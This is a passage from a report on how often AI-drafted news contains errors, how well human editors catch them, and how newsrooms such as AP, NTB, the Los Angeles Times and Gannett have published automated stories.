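The kinds of error Hagar and colleagues found are more useful than the rate. The models rarely got a name or a number wrong, although they made up several quotes. More often they overinterpreted, describing an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated that, or presenting a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact. The errors also clustered, with an average of four in each faulty Gemini answer. An editor who checks only names and figures would miss most of these errors, so Hagar and colleagues advise checking who made each claim and whether the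 draft accurately represents the document's argument.

The EBU and BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI answers, but this figure is easy to misuse because the study tested public chatbots answering questions about the news, not newsroom drafting tools. Participants from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, slant and the separation of opinion from fact, and found a problem of any size in 81% of them.

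Much of this doesn't carry over to drafting. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers, and Gemini accounted for many of them. Typically, a link was missing or led to a page that didn't support the claim. A tool that summarises one finished story has no links to get wrong. Many of the factual errors came from old information. For example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope in late May 2025, although he had died in April.

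The results for accuracy and quotes are more relevant. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, and the four assistants differed little. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with the quote's accuracy. In some cases the chatbot changed a quote that was correct in the article it cited. A tool working from a reporter's notes could make the same error.

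Results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories and on questions that mix fact with opinion. An average across all subjects would therefore be a poor guide to any one type of story.

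The study replaced an earlier BBC one, which found significant problems in 51% of answers from December 2024. The figure was 37% in the BBC's share of the newer test, a real improvement if the two samples are comparable. Both samples were fairly small, at 362 and 237 answers, and the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some of the assistants. There appears to have been no later round, so the latest results are more than a year old.

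Xia and colleagues' browser results don't really conflict with the discouraging results of these chatbot studies, although their paper presents them as a correction, because summarising an open page is much easier than searching the web.

### What two people in one company see

Newsrooms have published very few error rates of their own. For the Fortune article *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations about checking AI text. He is a professor at the University of Bergen, and his research centre receives money from two of the three, Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende, a regional daily it owns.

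At Bergens Tidende, a model writes a short version of each finished story, and the reporter and an editor check it. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, guessed that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. On fabrications, he wrote, "Almost never hallucinations". Johanna Johansson, who works in Schibsted's AI unit, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common".

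Both claims can be right. Vold meant the summary of a text the reporter has just finished, where the model's input contains all the facts. Johansson meant AI-generated content in general, which includes tasks that give a model more opportunity to make things up. Trattner adds that a reporter who knows the story may also spot the remaining errors faster, and he can't separate that effect from the effect of the easier task.

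Volume may matter too. Bergens Tidende's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, while Schibsted's largest newspaper, VG, publishes about 200 articles. If one AI text in a hundred contained a fabrication, the smaller paper would meet one about once a week and VG two a day. (The 1% is only an illustration, since neither paper has published a rate.)

Vold's fixes also differ from the errors that researchers count. Xia's method would give a perfect score to a summary that left out the main point, as long as the article supported every sentence in the summary. The Washington Post's testers, who failed at least 68% of their podcast scripts, judged whether a script could be published as it stood, which is closer to Vold's question. But a chatty script needs jokes and transitions that aren't in the article, so a model has more chances to make mistakes than it does in a short summary.

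VG uses one model to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for new articles, and a second to check the suggestions. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the checker rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. This rejection rate is not an error rate, because the checker may reject good suggestions and approve bad ones.

### How often people get stories wrong

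Journalists made many mistakes before they had AI. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, measured them by surveying sources, people with first-hand knowledge of the events in a story, and asking what the newspaper had got wrong.

In a survey of 3,287 stories published in 2005, sources found errors in 61%, an average of 1.36 per story. In seven earlier American surveys, going back to 1936, the share ranged from 41% to 60%, according to a table from Maier's paper that Jonathan Stray reproduced on his website. The 61% seems to include subjective complaints. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, by Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, puts the American figure for factual errors alone at 48%. They repeated the survey in Europe and found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories. Poynter (2012) reported that too few Italian sources replied for firm conclusions.

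These rates need some discounting. Maier relied on sources to identify the errors, and a source can misremember events or resent an accurate story. Some of the errors were as minor as a wrong age or job title. The American surveys are also about twenty years old, and nobody seems to have repeated them on that scale.

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) describes the kinds of mistakes people make, but not how often they make them. It sorts 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 corrected a wrong word and 79 a wrong number. Nikkei had printed "per barrel" for "per gallon" and "two tons" for 20,000 tons, and had often written a name with a wrong Japanese character that is pronounced the same way. Among 620 hallucinated answers in two collections used for testing language models,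 the researchers found only one slip involving a misread character, a lost digit or a wrong unit.

People and models seem to make different kinds of mistakes. People mistype, while models tend to overstate or substitute a plausible but wrong name. Part of this difference may come from using published corrections as evidence of human error, because a newspaper can easily correct a wrong unit of measurement but rarely prints a correction admitting that a sentence was slanted.

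Maier's 48% can't be compared directly with the results for the browser summaries to show that the summaries are more accurate. Maier's sources compared a story with what had actually happened, whereas Xia's method compares a summary with the story. If the story is wrong, a faithful summary can repeat the mistake and still pass. Any errors the summary introduces are in addition to the reporter's.

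Maier's figure is also for stories that newspapers had already edited, while the figure for AI drafts is for unedited text. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would require people and models to summarise the same articles and the same judges to score the summaries without knowing who or what wrote each one.

### Why corrections undercount errors

Counting published corrections can greatly understate how often newspapers make errors. Maier checked how often ten American dailies corrected theirs. To avoid alerting reporters, he collected the stories before sending out any surveys, according to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007). He counted only hard errors, such as wrong names or addresses. About 69% of the 3,600 sources replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers had corrected 23 of those stories,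 less than 2%, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles, Slate reported.

Before an error is corrected, somebody has to notice it and complain, and the newsroom has to agree to print a correction. Few people complain, and most of those who do don't get a correction. When 130 of Maier's sources asked for one, the papers published four, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*.

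Errors in AI text can go unrecorded for the same reasons, and for some extra ones. A publisher can simply take down a bad summary, as Bloomberg did, and a listener to a personalised podcast may have no copy to complain about. Bloomberg's three dozen corrections are therefore a minimum count of its errors. Vold says that, as far as Bergens Tidende knows, it has never published a critical mistake in a short version, but this also covers only the mistakes it knows about.

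Publicity can also raise the number of corrections. Few newspaper stories get the scrutiny that the Post's own staff gave its podcast. An AI product with more corrections than the sports desk may be less accurate, or it may just have more people checking it.

### The rates side by side

| Task | What counts as an error | Rate | Date of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser summary of one news article (Xia and colleagues) | Sentence the article contradicts, or doesn't support | 2.5% of sentences contradicted, 14.7% unverifiable | February–March 2026 |
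| Summary of a supplied text, many subjects (Vectara) | Summary that an automatic detector flags | 3.3% for the best model, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 |
| Answer from a set of 10 to 300 documents (Hagar and colleagues) | At least one hallucination in the answer | 30% of answers | July–August 2025 |
| Public chatbot's answer to a news question (EBU and BBC) | Accuracy problem that a journalist rates significant | 20% of answers | May–June 2025 |
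| Short version of a finished story (Trattner) | Anything the paper would fix, including grammar | About 10%, an editor's guess | 2026 |
| Newspaper story by a person (Porlezza and colleagues) | Factual error that a source reports | 48% of US stories | Survey published in 2005 |

The newspaper row can't be compared with the others because it is the only one in which people checked the text against events they knew at first hand. The percentages in the browser row are of sentences and those in the other rows are of whole texts, so the browser figures will look lower even if the tool is no better. The Vectara and Bergens Tidende rows both cover summaries of a supplied text, but the errors are unsupported statements in the Vectara row and mostly problems of grammar and emphasis in the Bergens Tidende row. The two rows for answers are the most comparable, but they differ in their questions, sources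 and thresholds for what counts as an error.

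## How much does a human check catch, and what does it cost?

Most error rates measured so far are for unedited machine text. The number of those errors that reach readers depends on the check that follows. If e is the share of drafts that contain an error and c is the check's catch rate, the share of published items that contain an error is e(1 − c).

Suppose a newsroom's tool writes 200 drafts a day and 2% of them, or four, contain a severe error. If editors catch 75% of those, they still approve and publish one draft with a severe error a day, or 365 a year.

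The newsroom can reduce that number by improving the tool or the check. Halving e to 1% would cut it to one severe error every two days if editors still caught 75%. If the better drafts made editors less careful and c fell to 50%, the newsroom would be back at one a day.

A second reader helps too. If the second reader caught half of what the first missed, one missed error a day would become one every two days. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the second reader usually knows that someone has already approved the text, and a plausible error can fool both readers.

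The formula uses a single catch rate, c, but the actual rate differs by type of error. An editor will notice almost every clumsy sentence but may miss a quote that the draft attributes to the wrong official. No newsroom seems to have published a catch rate for its own reviewers. To calculate one, a newsroom would need to know how many errors its drafts contained before review. It can't get that number from published corrections, which badly undercount errors.

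The technology site CNET was an early case of AI copy that needed many corrections even after editing. Around the start of 2023 it published 77 AI-drafted articles, mostly explainers on personal finance, and said its editors had reviewed and fact-checked them. One article gave the first-year interest on a $10,000 deposit at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. Readers found errors that the editors had missed, according to What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI*, and The Verge reported at the time that CNET had corrected 41 of the 77 articles (53%). Many of the corrections were small, such as completing a company name, but more than half of the articles presumably still had errors after editing.

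### Why people miss errors in machine text

Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the software gave no warning, as when an editor skips a date because the fact-checking program didn't flag it. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction from the software, for example by accepting a "correction" to a sentence that was right.

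In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", about industrial plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine is hard. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and their attention fades within about half an hour when little happens. They also lose the skill they would need to take over, because they no longer practice it.

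At a 2% error rate, an editor reads 50 drafts on average for each one with a severe error, and learns from the other 49 to trust the tool. If the newsroom improves the tool, severe errors become rarer, so the editor may trust it more and check less carefully. The error rate (e) and the share of errors the editor catches (c) are therefore unlikely to be independent.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant tried to solve seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents,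 but it costs five.

Participants who had access to the chatbot, a version of ChatGPT, could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short, confident explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, but only 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access to it also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people given more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident.

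The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, about as often as participants without a time limit (74.6%). But with the time limit, people who regularly used the chatbot solved only 12.1% of the puzzles it got wrong, compared with 20.4% without the limit.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants more careful. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still followed the chatbot in most of the cases where it was wrong. Because the money and the feedback were introduced together, the results don't show which of the two worked.

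Across all three experiments, participants who had consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one 19.7% of the time. This share rose to 37.1% with money and feedback and fell to 6.2% under time pressure. If an editor caught 19.7% of bad drafts, the newsroom with four bad drafts a day would publish more than three of them on average.

An editor's catch rate is probably higher than that, because an editor is paid to look for faults and usually has the source to hand, while participants turned to the chatbot for an answer. The puzzles also made errors hard to catch, since the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild". But about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion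 than an editor has with a tool that is right 98% of the time.

Of the parts of the third experiment, newsrooms most obviously lack feedback. An editor who misses an error usually hears about it only if a reader complains. An audit sample would give reviewers a regular record of the errors they had missed.

No one seems to have published an experiment that gave journalists AI drafts with known errors and counted how many they found. The nearest study is *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), which had researchers edit the abstracts of scientific papers. On average they changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. Most of the difference came from the text itself, because people edited an abstract less when they found it easy to read. Frequent users of AI and people with high trust in it edited no differently from the rest.

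The experiment counted changes, not missed errors, and a good text may need only light editing. The result is still a warning for newsrooms, because a made-up quote can be as easy to read as a real one.

### The Norwegian election quizzes

*The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) follows four Norwegian newsrooms (the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the tabloids VG and Dagbladet) through the parliamentary election of September 2025. Between January and November, the researchers did 13 interviews with nine people. They interviewed each newsroom's AI manager before and after the election, and five journalists who worked on the party selection quizzes.

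In these quizzes, voters answer questions about policy and see which parties agree with them most. Users completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times and VG's 2.2 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes, so even a small slant could have reached a large part of the electorate. 2025 was the first year that journalists used language models to help make the quizzes.

All four newsrooms had a rule that a person should approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked. The managers trusted their journalists to review it well. Dagbladet's manager said source criticism should be "part of the spinal cord" in their profession.

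TV2 assigned its quiz to a student intern because the experienced political reporters had other work. She had a background in politics but not in political journalism. She used an in-house tool built around the party programmes, along with Google's NotebookLM, and had training in assessing their output critically. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but not always when it looked right. Four or five errors ended up in the quiz, which she attributed to her own incomplete checking or to problems of definition. She said she would rather have done the work by hand if she had had the time.

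Her method is a natural way to check a draft, and it catches errors that look wrong, but it almost always misses plausible ones.

One AI-generated question contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use to argue against it. The intern didn't recognise the phrase as partisan, and took it out only after she sent the quiz round for comments and an economics journalist noticed it. A fact check would probably have passed the question, because the problem was its slanted wording.

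Reisjå and Løvlie point out that catching the error depended on the economics journalist having time to read the quiz, the intern trusting the objection, and the newsroom employing someone who knew the subject. A company that adopts AI to publish more with fewer people puts that time and expertise at risk.

The Dagbladet journalist checked his quiz by putting the same questions to two AI systems and looking up the facts wherever their answers differed. This method misses any mistake that both systems make. Colleagues also checked the quiz, but he didn't know whether they had used AI. If they had, their check may have had the same weakness.

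At NRK, the most experienced quiz maker in the study ended up using AI the least. He had planned to rely on it heavily, and NRK had added more parties and questions to the quiz because it expected the tool to save work. He found errors in the output, some serious, and decided that correcting them took longer than doing the job himself, which left him with what he called "an insane amount of work".

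The intern and the NRK journalist used different tools, so their experiences aren't a fair comparison. But the journalist may have found his tool slower because, as an expert, he saw more of its faults. If so, the staff least able to check an AI tool will be the most enthusiastic when a newsroom asks how much time it saves.

The study's title refers to a longer-term problem. Newsrooms depend on experienced journalists to catch the tool's errors, but journalists gain that experience by doing the work the tool now does. VG had gone furthest in encouraging its journalists to use AI. It required them to run any new idea past an AI service before discussing it with a colleague, and during the election a record 60% of them were using AI, against a target of 80%.

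The study shows newsrooms using AI in place of expertise, since none of the quiz makers at TV2, VG or Dagbladet had made such a quiz before. It doesn't show that anyone's skills declined, which ten months of interviews could hardly detect. The argument that skills decline rests on Bainbridge and on research in other fields. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of endoscopy which suggests that doctors who get used to AI assistance become worse at spotting problems without it. The Norwegian study is also small, and Reisjå was on leave from a job at NRK while she did it.

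*On Controlled Change* (Dodds et al., 2025) gives a more hopeful view, based on interviews in Dutch newsrooms. Journalists there tested AI tools deliberately, stayed aware of the tools' limits and kept treating them as aids to their own judgment. In one newsroom, staff listed what they wanted AI to do and gave the list to the IT department.

The Norwegian newsrooms had some of the same control. All four had considered replacing the quizzes with AI-powered versions but shelved the idea, partly because the answers weren't accurate enough. Managers stopped products they could see were failing, but individual errors still got through in a product everyone considered safe.

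Chris Quinn, the Cleveland editor, has raised the idea of staffing his AI rewrite desk with reporters straight out of college, so they can learn what makes a good story, CJR reported. By Reisjå and Løvlie's reasoning, that would give the first check to the people least equipped for it. But it might also build the judgment the two researchers fear newsrooms will lose, especially as the reporter who gathered the facts still reads each draft last.

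### What a check costs

Vold, the development editor at Bergens Tidende, estimated for Trattner how long it takes to check the paper's AI-written short versions of stories and how long it takes to write them by hand, though nobody timed either task. A reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version of their own story, and an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.

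AI drafting probably saves the newspaper time, but not much. If an editor would also check a story written by a reporter, AI drafting saves one to five minutes of a reporter's time per story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day across 15 to 20 stories. If the editor's check is extra work, AI drafting can take longer, because the slowest draft takes four minutes to check and a quick reporter can write the story in three.

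Checking a summary is quick here because the reporter remembers who said what and which point matters most, so a mistake stands out. Anyone else has to open the source, find the right passage and compare it with the draft. For a story built from several documents, that can take longer than writing the story.

Trattner contrasts Bergens Tidende with the offices in two employee surveys, where employers often give the checking to someone who didn't do the work. In one, by the software company Workday, 3,200 employees reported spending nearly 40% of the time AI saved them on rework. In the other, by the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford, 1,150 American employees said it took nearly two hours to deal with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates and cover longer documents than a news summary.

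NRK tried to analyse 10,000 TikTok videos about the election, far too many for staff to watch. Its AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that staff couldn't have reviewed 10,000 AI-generated fact checks either. Even at two minutes each, that would have taken 333 hours. NRK settled for a smaller project to find out which parliamentary candidates' videos drew the most engagement.

Even reporters who know a story well can miss errors in an AI version of it. The newspaper chain McClatchy has a tool that rewrites its reporters' finished stories for different audiences, and it tells staff that the tool does not add, change or invent facts. In April 2026 the tool rewrote a Sacramento Bee story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a congressman. One sentence in the new version mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026).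 Reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake.

McClatchy disputes that description. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor changed it after publication because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Either way, the journalists missed the problem, though they were best placed to notice it. CJR suggests that the extra work of checking may be to blame. Or the reporters may have known the story too well. Someone who remembers which woman said what can read the right meaning into a sentence that would confuse a new reader.

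A reporter's check works best on facts and quotes, while a colleague who hasn't seen the story may be better at spotting a sentence that could mislead. Bergens Tidende uses both checks. The Daily Beast tried AI summaries of about 150 words each, and an error got through despite the guardrails (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*).

Some faults can't be seen in the finished item. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, many of whom use AI tools to find and research stories. Those tools affect which sources and viewpoints a journalist comes across. An editor who approves the story sees the sources it includes but cannot tell which ones the tool left out, so a final read catches almost none of these omissions.

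Other faults appear only across many items. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the example of translations that use male pronouns too often. He said in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that nobody can detect this in one text, but it becomes visible in 10,000.

### How many items can one person check?

One writer at the business site Quartz, Cris Tolomia, published at least 52 articles, or roughly 20,000 words, on October 8, 2026, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026). The subjects included dog breeds, AI drug research, stock market moves and cybersecurity. Most of the site's AI-assisted content is rewritten from other sources. Waugh inferred the heavy use of AI from the volume of articles and from an AI detection tool, and such tools can be wrong.

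A person who publishes fifty stories in an eight-hour day has at most 9.6 minutes for each. An average article of about 400 words takes less than two minutes to read, so one person could read all of them. But the 9.6 minutes also have to cover choosing the subject, producing the text and posting it, which leaves little time to open the original source. No one can know dog breeds, drug research and the stock market well enough to skip that step. A Cleveland.com reporter who files four stories a day has up to two hours for each, though reporting takes up much of that time.

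Nick Lichtenberg, who uses AI to write a large number of stories for Fortune, told an interviewer that he goes back to the original documents to confirm his facts and asks companies for comment. He admitted that this is less thorough than the work of magazine fact-checkers, according to Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*

Scroll, an Indian news site, instead limited how much AI-assisted output its staff are expected to review. Sannuta Raghu, its head of AI product, told the Reuters Institute that staff were checking AI-assisted text very closely, including material they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing, and that this was causing fatigue. She gave no figure for the limit. The limit fits Bainbridge's point about attention, because a reviewer is unlikely to check the fortieth item of the day as carefully as the first.

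A cap also makes clear how much staff time review takes. Without one, a newsroom can double its AI drafts without adding editors and still formally comply with its rule about human approval. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI work at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, worried about this because reviewing falls to middle managers who are already fully occupied.

### Strengthen the check, or rely on it less

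One response to weak review is to improve it. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, argue that organisations have to value human oversight of AI and budget for it. For a newsroom, that could mean setting a cap like Scroll's, sending drafts to people who know the subject, and telling reviewers what they missed. Younger journalists could also write some stories without AI, so that they learn what a good one looks like. Results so far support at least part of this. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, money and feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, and a specialist caught what TV2's intern could not.

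However, catching each severe error takes more review time as the tool improves. If a check takes t minutes, the time spent per severe error caught is t/(e × c). In the example of 200 drafts a day, checking each draft for two minutes takes six hours and 40 minutes and catches three severe errors, or about two hours and 13 minutes per error. If a better model reduced the rate of severe errors from 2% to 0.2%, each error caught would take more than 22 hours of checking, even if the editors stayed just as alert. A publisher could reasonably ask whether spending that time on something else would prevent more harm.

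The other response is to stop relying on item-by-item approval where it adds little. The Reuters Institute article recommends keeping human oversight but designing systems that don't depend on people catching every error. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms should also have people look for patterns across the whole output. Raghu is working on a system that labels each sentence of a story with where it came from and who said it. Such labels could save time for a checker who didn't report the story, because they wouldn't have to search for the source.

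Without a human check, every error in the drafts is published. If editors catch a share c of the errors, removing the check multiplies published errors by 1/(1 − c). The number rises by a quarter if editors catch 20% of errors, and quadruples if they catch 75%. People who favour the second approach sometimes argue that a check that misses a lot might as well be dropped, but that depends on how much it misses. A newsroom can't work this out from a list of embarrassing mistakes, because editors could regularly let errors through at either catch rate.

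In the example with four bad drafts a day, editors who catch 75% of them prevent three severe errors, and a newspaper seems unlikely to give that up to save less than seven hours of editing. Editors who catch 20% prevent fewer than one, and might do more good by spending those hours on a smaller number of drafts about subjects they know.

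## Which news has been published automatically, and under what conditions?

In October 2014, the Associated Press began sending company earnings stories to its customers without anyone at AP reading each one first. By 2016 the Norwegian News Agency was doing the same with football reports. Both agencies used software that predates today's language models and wrote from tables of data, so these cases show how automatic publishing works when a program can vary its output very little.

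### Company earnings at the Associated Press

Until 2014, AP's reporters wrote about 300 earnings stories a quarter and did the calculations by hand. One reporter compared the work to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis", according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge of business news, began testing automation in December 2012.

Two outside companies supply the system. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research use regulatory filings, share prices and press releases to build a feed of the numbers AP has requested (Roush, 2015, *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories*). Software from Automated Insights uses the feed to produce a story of 150 to 300 words within seconds. AP worked out the structure of the stories with Automated Insights, according to Colford in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*.

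An Associated Press story on Netflix from January 2024 shows how little judgment automated earnings reports require. Netflix had earned $2.11 a share, and analysts surveyed by Zacks had expected $2.20, so the story said the results "did not meet Wall Street expectations". Revenue was $8.83 billion against a forecast of $8.72 billion, so the story said revenue beat forecasts. It ended with a note that Automated Insights had generated the story from Zacks data.

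AP started publishing automated stories in July 2014. At first, a team of five reporters checked every story before publication, comparing it with the company's press release, checking the spelling and calculations, and having errors fixed. "The tap isn't fully open yet," Ferrara told Poynter (2014) that month. In October, AP began sending the stories straight to its wire, with a plan to spot-check them.

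The number of stories rose to more than 3,000 a quarter by early 2015 and then to 3,700. Ferrara said automation had freed about a fifth of his staff's time.

Philana Patterson, the editor who oversaw AP's switch to automated earnings stories, said testing had turned up "a fair number of errors". In *Automated earnings stories multiply*, she said that mistakes had since become rare and that almost all of them came from a wrong number entered at the start. She also said AP made far fewer errors than when reporters wrote the stories by hand. That is plausible, because the software doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, but AP gave no error figures for either period.

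In July 2015 an AP story said Netflix shares had fallen 71% since January, although they had doubled. Netflix had just split each share into seven, as Business Insider's *Humans* explained. A share that doubles in price and then splits into seven sells for two-sevenths of its old price, which looks like a fall of 71%. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* suggested that the feed might also have contained earnings estimates from before the split, but it couldn't confirm the cause. If the software compared two correct share prices, the mistake happened because the system had no rule for a split, not because someone had entered a wrong number, as in the kind of mistake Patterson had described.

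An accurate story can also mislead. In February 2016 AP reported that revenue at the advertising company Tremor Video had fallen 30%, but the two totals it compared weren't comparable because the company had restated some of its figures. Andrew Posen, Tremor Video's head of investor relations, told IR Impact (*How automated financial news is changing quarterly earnings coverage*, 2018) that the shares dropped 15%. He accepted that the story was correct but said it lacked context. The story may not have caused the drop, since investors could also read the results themselves. When a company reports an error in a story, AP's news desk routinely updates it.

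By the time of the Netflix mistake, AP had probably released about 9,000 stories without individual checks. People noticed that mistake because it was about Netflix, so one notorious error in 9,000 stories isn't good evidence of a low error rate. Many of the additional stories covered companies that AP had previously ignored, and a mistake about one of those could easily go unnoticed. AP still automates earnings reports, according to Straight Arrow News' *These newspapers are using reporters' names on AI-written articles*. That suggests its customers are satisfied, but it doesn't show how often the stories contain errors.

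### Football in Norway

After extensive testing, the Norwegian News Agency (NTB) stopped having people read its automated football reports before publication, according to *Norwegian News Agency is betting on automation for football coverage*. NTB wanted speed, and its software wrote a match report of six to eight paragraphs in five to ten seconds. The report was online within 30 seconds of the final whistle. The facts came from a live-score database that people kept up to date and a second database of past results and other history.

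During testing, the software named a player who had scored an own goal as the winner of the game. An editor was still checking each report, so the mistake never reached the website. Helen Vogt, NTB's head of innovation, said the agency would have recovered even if it had been published, because "there's no big disaster that can happen with football".

Automation also let NTB cover matches that interest only the players' friends and families. Those matches would otherwise have had no report, so an occasional mistake is easier to accept. Vogt said the software was more accurate than people and didn't repeat its mistakes, but she gave no error rate.

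Pashevich (2018) interviewed 11 journalists, developers and scholars in Norway, Sweden and Germany for *Automation of news production in Norway* and concluded that automation suits only certain tasks and newsrooms.

### Earthquakes and fires in California

The Los Angeles Times's Quakebot puts data from US Geological Survey (USGS) alerts into an article template. In June 2017, it reported a 1925 earthquake as new. Researchers at Caltech were updating the location of the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake in a database. The notification software misread the year as 2025, treated the record as a new event and emailed an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). The Times published an article and a tweet, then retracted the article 20 minutes later, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver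 over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017).

There were several reasons to doubt the alert. The BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* reported that few other news organisations reacted because it was dated eight years in the future. Claims Journal (2017) noted that millions of people would have felt a real earthquake of that size, and that the USGS emails warn that no seismologist has reviewed them. The risk wasn't new to the Times. Three years earlier, Quakebot's creator, Ken Schwencke, had told Slate (2014) that false alerts sometimes triggered a report.

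Quakebot may not have been publishing automatically. The Times told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each Quakebot article before publication, though the newspaper also called the tweet automated. If an editor did approve the article, the approval added little, because the editor was probably looking at the same alert as the software. The USGS later began requiring a person to confirm such alerts.

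An editor at the Times still reviews Quakebot articles, but they can go out within minutes, according to SCEC (2025), a California earthquake research centre. The San Francisco Chronicle requires at least one journalist to verify each story from its own earthquake bot. A Chronicle staff member told the local news site 48 Hills that the bot still saves time because setting up a new article in the paper's publishing systems is slow, especially at night.

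The Sacramento Bee appears not to filter the notifications that its earthquake and wildfire bots turn into posts. SFist (2026) reported that in March 2026 the bots were producing dozens of posts a day, one for every notification. Some posts reported earthquakes that had not happened, a magnitude 3.7 near Bonny Doon and a 3.2 near Shaver Lake. The USGS deleted both notices, but the Bee's posts stayed up with links to the missing pages.

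The wildfire bot also reported a nonexistent fire in Ventura County. The state fire agency, Cal Fire, alerted the Bee, which apologised and blamed an error in data from the National Interagency Fire Center. SFist thought the bot had confused Ventura County with Valencia County in New Mexico, where a fire had broken out on a Wednesday. That explanation is doubtful because Hoodline's *Correction* (2026) dates the false report to Tuesday, March 24, possibly before the New Mexico fire started.

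Within hours, Hoodline repeated the Bee's automated error in an AI-assisted article of its own and had to write a correction.

The notice to readers from the Sacramento Bee's earthquake and wildfire bots once joked that "no human journalist was harmed in this experiment". It now says the posts use AI "based on templates created, reviewed and edited by journalists", according to San Francisco Download's *Sacramento Bee's AI Earthquake and Wildfire Bots Spread Misinformation* (2026). Readers could easily think a journalist had reviewed the post, when journalists may have reviewed only the template. By contrast, TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reported that editors themselves operate the language-model tool of the Bee's owner, McClatchy.

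### School sports at Gannett

In August 2023, Gannett, the largest newspaper chain in the United States, began using Lede AI to report high school games. The Columbus Dispatch and other Gannett papers published dozens of reports based on simple score data, according to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023). Lede AI promised on its website to publish its briefs "to your website automatically", as Awful Announcing noted.

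Duffy reported in *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* that one Gannett report on a boys' soccer match printed the software's placeholders for the winning and losing teams' mascots in place of the names. Another report called a football game a "close encounter of the athletic kind". Readers mocked the stories online, and Gannett paused the service within about two weeks. ITPro Today's *Gannett Halts AI-Written Sports Recaps After Readers Mocked the Stories* (2023) reported that Gannett also added notices to the articles already published.

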